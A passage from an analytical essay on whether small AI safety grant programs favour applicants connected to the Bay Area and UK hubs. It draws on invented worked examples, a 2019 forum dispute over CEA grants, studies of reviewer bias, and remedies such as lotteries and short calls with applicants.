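This only works well if the funder can renew a successful grant quickly. A funder that already knows a group should need less time to check it, so the funder could review the first course's results in month 4 and decide within a few weeks. A funder that can't promise a quick decision could include a three-month reserve, which the group would return if other money arrived in time. For the imaginary group, the reserve raises the grant from $42,000 to $63,000, so the same $420,000 pays for six groups instead of ten.

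## Do funding decisions favour people already connected to the hubs?

Lyptus Research in Sydney got its funding from a regrantor who was already in touch with its founder. A contact like that can help an applicant hear about a program, decide to apply, and get approved. Complaints about favoritism are usually about approval, but help with the first two can matter more.

In this invented example, the hubs and the rest of the world each have 1,000 people who could run a good project, and the program approves 10% of the applications from each group.

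| | In the hubs | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People who could run a good project | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hear about the program | 600 | 200 |
| Apply | 300 | 60 |
| Get a grant | 30 | 6 |

Hub residents get five times as many grants as people elsewhere from a program that treats every application alike. If the program doubled its approval rate for people elsewhere, they would get 12 grants, up from 6. If it instead made sure that 600 of them heard about it, and the same share applied, they would get 18 without any change in the approval standard.

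### Why recipients' addresses prove nothing

Suppose a program receives 1,000 applications and makes 100 grants, 60 of them to hub residents. Whether this looks fair depends on how many hub residents applied.

| Applications from hub residents | Approved, hub residents | Approved, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 20% | 6% |

Hub residents could dominate a list of recipients because more of them apply or because their applications succeed more often. Only a higher success rate suggests that they have an advantage at approval, and even success rates can mislead. If people outside the hubs apply only when they have an unusually strong project, equal rates would mean that the program is holding them to a higher standard. Unequal rates could be fair if hub residents have better projects on average.

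Few funders publish enough data to compare even the success rates of applicants from different countries. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute, is much larger than a small-grants program but is among the more open. The institute reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees. These totals show that news of the program spread widely, but not whether applicants from some countries did better than others.

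The table compares what funders have published about their applicants. A dash marks a missing figure. The last row covers a program for effective altruism groups.

| Program | Applications | Success by region | Success by earlier contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023–24 | 825 | – | – |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | – | – |
| SFF main round, 2026 | about 200 evaluated | – | – |
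| BlueDot Impact | – | – | – |
| Manifund regranting | – | – | – |
| Alignment Project | more than 800 | – | – |
| Community Building Grants, to 2019 | – | Five regions | Yes |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) figure also leaves out most applicants without a Speculation Grant, the group it is most important to count, because they had dropped out before the count began.

Outsiders could partly answer this question for grantmaking.ai, where most of each application was public, by reading the 581 applications, noting where each applicant lived, and comparing the 33 winners with the rest. For the other programs, only the funder has the data.

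### The 2019 dispute over community-building grants

The most detailed analysis by region dates from 2019 and covers three programs that funded effective altruism community building, not AI safety grants. The anonymous writer, who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, had unsuccessfully sought money from at least one of the channels discussed and acknowledged that they might benefit from reforms.

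The main finding was that just over half of the money went to people or projects with close ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London, and 85% went to European efforts. The three programs differed a great deal:

- Community Building Grants paid the staff of local groups and had given about $1.4 million. European groups received 89.5% of the funded staff. Geneva alone had 15.3%, more than all groups outside Europe combined. Groups in Oxford, Cambridge and London had 24%.
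- EA Grants gave about $480,000 in its first round in 2017. Of the money for community projects, 56% went to Bay Area projects connected with the rationality movement and 27% to philosophy projects connected with Oxford.
- The EA Meta Fund supported organizations that help other projects. Four of its five managers lived in London and the fifth in Hong Kong. Leaving out its grants to three large organizations, 24% of the money went outside Europe, mostly to Vancouver and the Bay Area.

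For the second and third programs, the writer sorted grants by the recipient's ties rather than residence. A grant for an Oxford graduate to study at Harvard counted as Oxford. The categories were ranked, so a recipient with ties to both London and the Bay Area counted as London, and "Rest of World" meant no ties to Europe or the Bay Area. This is a reasonable way to study networks, but it makes the British and European shares as large as possible, and readers can't compare them directly with figures based on addresses.

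The results are also better evidence that funding was concentrated in Europe than that it was concentrated in the hubs. If Oxford, Cambridge and London had 24% of the staff paid by Community Building Grants, and every North American position was in the Bay Area, about 66% of the staff would still have worked outside the hubs. Norway and the Czech Republic each had about a tenth of the staff. EA Grants is the only one of the three programs where the hubs clearly dominated in both Europe and North America.

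The writer's evidence on publicity is more relevant to small groups today. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced the second round of Community Building Grants less than three weeks before the deadline. It gave a budget cap of $150,000 but granted $463,000. CEA explained that the cap applied only to new grants and accepted that applicants could have misunderstood it. A group that expected 15 others to compete for $150,000 might reasonably have decided not to apply. People in the hubs didn't always hear about the program either. After the first round, one well-connected person asked roughly three people in the Bay Area whether they knew about it, and none did.

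### What CEA's own figures showed

Joan Gass, then CEA's managing director, replied that Europe did have more than its share. Europe had 85% of the money by the writer's count and 53% of the local groups in a survey. North America outside the Bay Area had 7% of the money and 25% of the groups. Gass thought some of the difference was legitimate, because several of the strongest groups were in Europe and European applicants included more national groups, which asked for larger sums.

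The right comparison is uncertain. Another commenter who had worked with the survey data pointed out that European groups made up about half of all groups but accounted for 62% of participants and 72% of new attendees. A European share of 85% looks much less extreme when compared with the share of new attendees.

Gass also published acceptance rates for Community Building Grants, which no AI safety program in the table above has done:

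| Applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 80% |
| Rest of Europe | 60% |
| Bay Area | 50% |
| United States outside the Bay Area | 80% |
| Rest of the world | 65–70% |
| Had earlier contact with the program lead | 70% |
| Had no earlier contact | 50% |

Applicants from the Bay Area did worst, and those from the rest of the United States did as well as British applicants, so there is no general preference for the hubs here. Earlier contact mattered more consistently. The program lead estimated that he had already spoken to half of the applicants for at least ten minutes or so, and those applicants succeeded more often.

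The 20-point gap may have a cause other than favoritism. Gass suggested that people who spoke to the lead understood the program better and could tell whether they were a good fit. Chance can't be ruled out either, because she didn't say how many people applied. If each group had 20 people, the rates would mean 14 acceptances against 10, a difference that could easily be luck. Luck would be a poor explanation if each group had 200.

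Speaking for CEA, Gass conceded that the closed rounds of EA Grants had relied too much on the grantmakers' own network, which was concentrated in a few places. She also listed signs of progress to look for, including earlier and wider announcements, more visits to distant groups, and a larger share of grants outside Europe.

The anonymous writer welcomed these but wanted CEA to publish how much it had actually given and how much it expected to give next. CEA had advertised a budget of $3.7 million for two of the programs. Gass answered that CEA had spent $688,875 on Community Building Grants in 2018 and probably no more than $1 million on EA Grants, less than half the advertised amount. The writer worried that other donors would leave local groups to CEA because they thought it had plenty of money for them. A small AI safety group could have the same problem today if donors assume that a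 large fund's announced budget already covers groups like it.

### Where the Long-Term Future Fund's managers lived

A separate exchange from 2019 shows how easily people get facts about decision-makers wrong. A forum user wrote that at least three of the four managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) lived in the Bay Area and probably had overlapping social networks. One manager replied that only he lived there full-time, and that the fund had deliberately chosen a team whose networks did not overlap. He said the others lived in Australia, Washington and New York, with one who traveled constantly and might move to Colorado.

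Another user then asked whether the New York manager, Matt Wage, was really in Hong Kong. The first manager checked and confirmed that Wage was.

The critic was wrong about where the five fund managers lived, but people in different cities can still know the same few hundred researchers from conferences and online forums. Rebecca Kagan, the fund's former manager, acknowledged that in its later years the managers relied heavily on people they already knew.

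### Who decides today

The public lists of current decision-makers give more information about their employers than about where they live. SFF's list, dated February 2025, names 18 of its roughly 40 Speculators. It doesn't give their locations, and the only indication of an employer is an email address at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

The launch post of *Lightcone Commons* describes seven evaluators for the first round. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Nate Soares is its president. The others are Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, Caleb Parikh of the LTFF, Yafah Edelman of the research organization Epoch AI, and the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Yudkowsky, Soares, Habryka and Mowshowitz are also on SFF's public list of Speculators.

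Fourteen people made grants in Manifund's 2025 regranting program, though two gave only $100 each. The other 12 include two people now at the AI company Anthropic, two at the AI Futures Project (which forecasts AI development), the head of MATS, and a team leader at Google DeepMind. Six of the 34 people Manifund would like as regrantors in 2026 work at Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco. The closest to a regional specialist on that list is Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, who is included as a successful former grantee.

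The people who approve small AI safety grants, then, are closely connected to the hubs through their employers and professional circles. Their published reasons for grants sometimes show this connection. On Manifund, Ethan Perez of Anthropic explained a $100,000 grant to the research organization Forethought by saying that its work had strongly influenced his own research. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and disclosed that her employer, the AI Futures Project, was working with it on new projects. Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, gave Lightcone another $10,000 and included a note on conflicts of interest.

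Neither kind of tie makes a grant a bad one. Perez, for example, was unusually well placed to judge whether Forethought's research was useful. But a group in Nairobi has neither advantage if no regrantor has read its work and it has never worked with a regrantor's employer.

### Counting recipients in one public list

None of these programs publishes a count of recipients by country. The next table sorts the 88 projects in Manifund's 2025 cycle by where they are based. The locations come from places named on the dashboard and the known bases of the four best-funded organizations. The two personal grants to Sean, the founder of Lyptus, are treated as based in Australia, where he lives. A project about a country does not count as being based there.

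| Base | Projects | Money from regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3 | $501,000 |
| Outside the hubs | 7 | $237,000 |
| Remote | 1 | $115,000 |
| Could not be placed | 77 | about $1.1 million |

The 77 unplaced projects are 88% of the total and received more than half of the money, so the table can't show how the program divides its grants between the hubs and elsewhere. A few recipients also dominate the rows that do have a location. Forethought, based in Oxford, received $365,000 of the hub money. Sean and Lyptus together received $223,000 of the money outside the hubs. The other four projects outside the hubs (a Los Angeles group, Safe AI Germany, travel to a New Zealand conference and a trip from China) received about $14,000 in total.

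Even a complete table of recipients couldn't show whether applicants in the hubs succeed more often, because Manifund doesn't publish where its unsuccessful applicants live. Manifund could fix both problems by asking for a country on its proposal form. Also asking whether the applicant had already spoken to a regrantor would allow the comparison that CEA made in 2019.

### What research on grant review has measured

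Economists have studied reviewers' ties in much larger programs. The best-known study, Danielle Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), used data on almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score proposals for research grants averaging $1.7 million. Reviewers may know more about work close to their own, but they may also simply prefer it, and the study tried to measure both effects.

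Her method had three parts:

1. She counted a reviewer and an applicant as related if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.
2. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members with similar qualifications, so the comparison isolates the effect of an influential tie.
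3. She measured the quality of each application by the publications and citations that came from the proposed work. For rejected applications she matched titles with papers the applicant soon published anyway, which was possible because NIH applicants often apply with nearly finished research.

Each additional related permanent committee member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, for example from 20% to about 20.6%. Reviewers favored work like their own over other work of the same quality, but they were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones in their own area. Li estimated that treating related applicants like everyone else would have lowered the quality of the funded research by 2–3%.

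The figures come from a draft, but the published version, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), similarly found that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3%.

*Connections and Scientific Grants* (Hu and Huang, 2022), however, found that connected researchers had an advantage at the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The study covered about 9,000 panel members and more than 230,000 grants, and counted researchers as connected if they had previously worked on a grant with a panel member. In years when that panel member sat on a review committee, connected researchers received more than twice as many grants. The effect was much smaller in other years, and it almost disappeared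 when the panel member was reviewing a different field or type of grant.

Connected researchers did noticeably worse when their contacts were off the panel, which suggests that they weren't winning simply because they were better. After winning a grant, they also published 9% fewer first-author papers and received 15% fewer citations than unconnected winners. Hu and Huang concluded that favoritism was the most likely explanation. Their paper is also a draft, and connections may play a different role in Chinese science than in American science.

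The two studies also measured different ties. Li's mainly reflect shared subject matter, since a reviewer can cite a stranger's paper, while Hu and Huang's are between people who have worked together. Relationships in AI safety often combine both, since a mentor typically knows a student's research and likes the student. Li's results are the better guide when a regrantor relies on technical knowledge, and Hu and Huang's are the better guide when the regrantor relies on friendship or loyalty.

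Small AI safety grants also have fewer safeguards than NIH grants. At the NIH, up to three people first assess each application, and the whole committee then votes on those that pass. A regrantor or Speculator can decide alone. Applicants for small grants have less finished work to show, so the decision-maker's impression of the person counts for more, whether or not it is accurate.

### How contacts change who applies

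Contacts can also affect who applies. Italian academia chooses the members of its national evaluation committees at random. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2019), in *Connections in scientific committees and applicants' self-selection*, found that candidates were less likely to apply when the draw put a colleague, coauthor or doctoral adviser on the committee. Those who did apply tended to get better evaluations from their contacts.

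An earlier version, *Connections in Scientific Committees and Applicants' Self-Selection* (2015), traced the drop mainly to researchers with weak records. Contacts probably gave weak candidates an honest warning, so the connected people who applied were a stronger group than usual. Ignoring this would exaggerate the advantage of having a contact by 29%. If the same correction applied to CEA's figures, the 20-point gap would shrink to about 15.5. The correction need not be the same size in a program for local groups, but it would probably still shrink the gap.

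By contrast, nobody tells strong candidates whom the funders don't know that they have a chance. In an interview with Love in *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li asked whether a researcher who expected reviewers to be biased against her field or institution would put as much effort into an application. A capable organizer in Jakarta who assumes, even wrongly, that the money goes to people in Berkeley may never apply, and success rates don't count people who never apply.

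### The case for using contacts, and the case against

Grantmakers openly use contacts because they can get information from them with little effort. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the organizers chose evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and referees. Habryka argues that applicants have a strong incentive to oversell themselves, so a funder can't take what they write at face value. Someone who worked with an applicant for six months knows things a funder can't learn from a form, such as whether the applicant finishes projects.

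Evaluators also need less time to assess applicants they already know. Mowshowitz spent more than the expected 30 hours on SFF's 2026 round and still felt short of time, even though he had already evaluated many of the applicants.

Some readers of the 2019 analysis thought concentrated funding might simply reflect where the best people were. One argued that the most dedicated people had moved to the hubs. Another compared grants with venture capital, arguing that investors rely on networks even though they have a strong financial incentive to find good companies anywhere, and that a capable founder should be able to get an introduction.

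The anonymous writer replied that the Bay Area accounted for only about a quarter of the world's venture capital, and that people might be moving to the hubs partly because the money was there. Another reader added that a local community, unlike a company, can't move to be near investors. For example, a training course for students in Manila has to be held there.

The networking argument also rests on the assumption that people who are better at getting introductions are better at the work. That may be roughly true of community organizers, who need to be good at meeting people. It is much less plausible for researchers, since someone can be good at mathematics but write poor emails and be unable to get an American visa.

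Relying on contacts also leads to mistakes that grantmakers can't easily see. They find out if a friend's project fails after they fund it, but if they ignore a stranger who would have succeeded with $10,000, the project usually doesn't happen and nobody records a mistake. A grantmaker can therefore believe for years that contacts lead to the best projects, because only those projects get a chance to succeed.

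Li's study doesn't answer this objection. It shows that informed reviewers help a committee choose among applications it already has, but many small grants begin with a regrantor looking for projects among acquaintances. The NIH results support asking a specialist about a stranger's proposal, but not waiting until a specialist happens to meet the stranger.

Using contacts, like making deeper checks, is easiest to defend for large grants and for work that could cause harm. A funder can back a $3,000 study group without using contacts.

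### How well the remedies work

Funders have tried several ways to reach people outside their networks. The table gives a rough judgment of what each one can do for an applicant without contacts.

| Remedy | Hearing about the program | Deciding to apply | Getting approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open form | Only if widely advertised | Helps | Little effect |
| Regrantors with different networks | Helps people near those networks | Helps the same people | Helps the same people |
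| Shared applications | Helps after the first application | Saves work | Helps if the judges differ |
| Local funders | Probably helps nearby | Probably helps nearby | Too early to tell |
| A short conversation with each applicant | No effect | May help | Probably helps |

An open application form is necessary, but a program also needs enough people who can assess the applications. When EA Grants held its open round in 2017, 722 people applied. Staff felt unqualified to assess many of the proposals and rejected most of those. The next round accepted only referrals and gave about $850,000 in 22 grants, nearly 80% more money than the open round. Too many applications had pushed the program back toward people its staff already knew. The same could happen to today's open programs if applications keep growing faster than the number of reviewers.

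Choosing regrantors with different networks has had the clearest effect on where money goes, though the evidence comes mostly from one person's decisions. In the table of Manifund projects, almost all of the money outside the hubs came from Joel Becker's support for Sean and Lyptus. A regrantor with contacts in Lagos could bring money to Nigeria in the same way. But that regrantor would also favour people they know, so it wouldn't help someone in Kampala whom they had never met.

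Funders also have to look for such people in new places. SFF invited readers of the forum LessWrong to suggest evaluators for its 2026 round. That was more open than choosing them privately, but LessWrong readers are likely to suggest people already well known there.

Shared applications help only people who have already applied somewhere. At Lightcone Commons, Mowshowitz plans to leave out applications outside his main interests, which should improve the decisions he does make. But everyone may then reasonably leave a local group's proposal for someone else to read. Someone has to be responsible for such proposals, ideally a person who has run a local group.

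Local funders may know applicants whom nobody in Berkeley has met. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin is an early example of one, but it is too new to judge. Local funding may not prevent favouritism, since Hu and Huang found it inside one country's own funding system. A funder in Warsaw could come to depend on a small local circle just as easily as one in San Francisco does.

An easier remedy is for funders to talk to applicants they don't know before deciding. CEA replaced its full application for Community Building Grants with a short expression of interest, so that more people would talk to the program lead early on. The lead considered ten minutes enough to count as earlier contact. Ten minutes with each of the 438 applicants who passed the screening at grantmaking.ai would have taken 73 hours, or about 24 hours for each of the three reviewers. That is a lot for part-time reviewers, but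 calls with only the 91 endorsed applicants would have taken about 15 hours in total.

Some critics of scientific peer review would go further and hold a lottery among all applications that pass a basic check. With 91 endorsed applications and money for 33, each would have had a 36% chance, regardless of whom the applicant knew. Reviewers could no longer pick the best of the 91, but this would probably matter very little for grants of a few thousand dollars, where they have only minutes to compare promising strangers.
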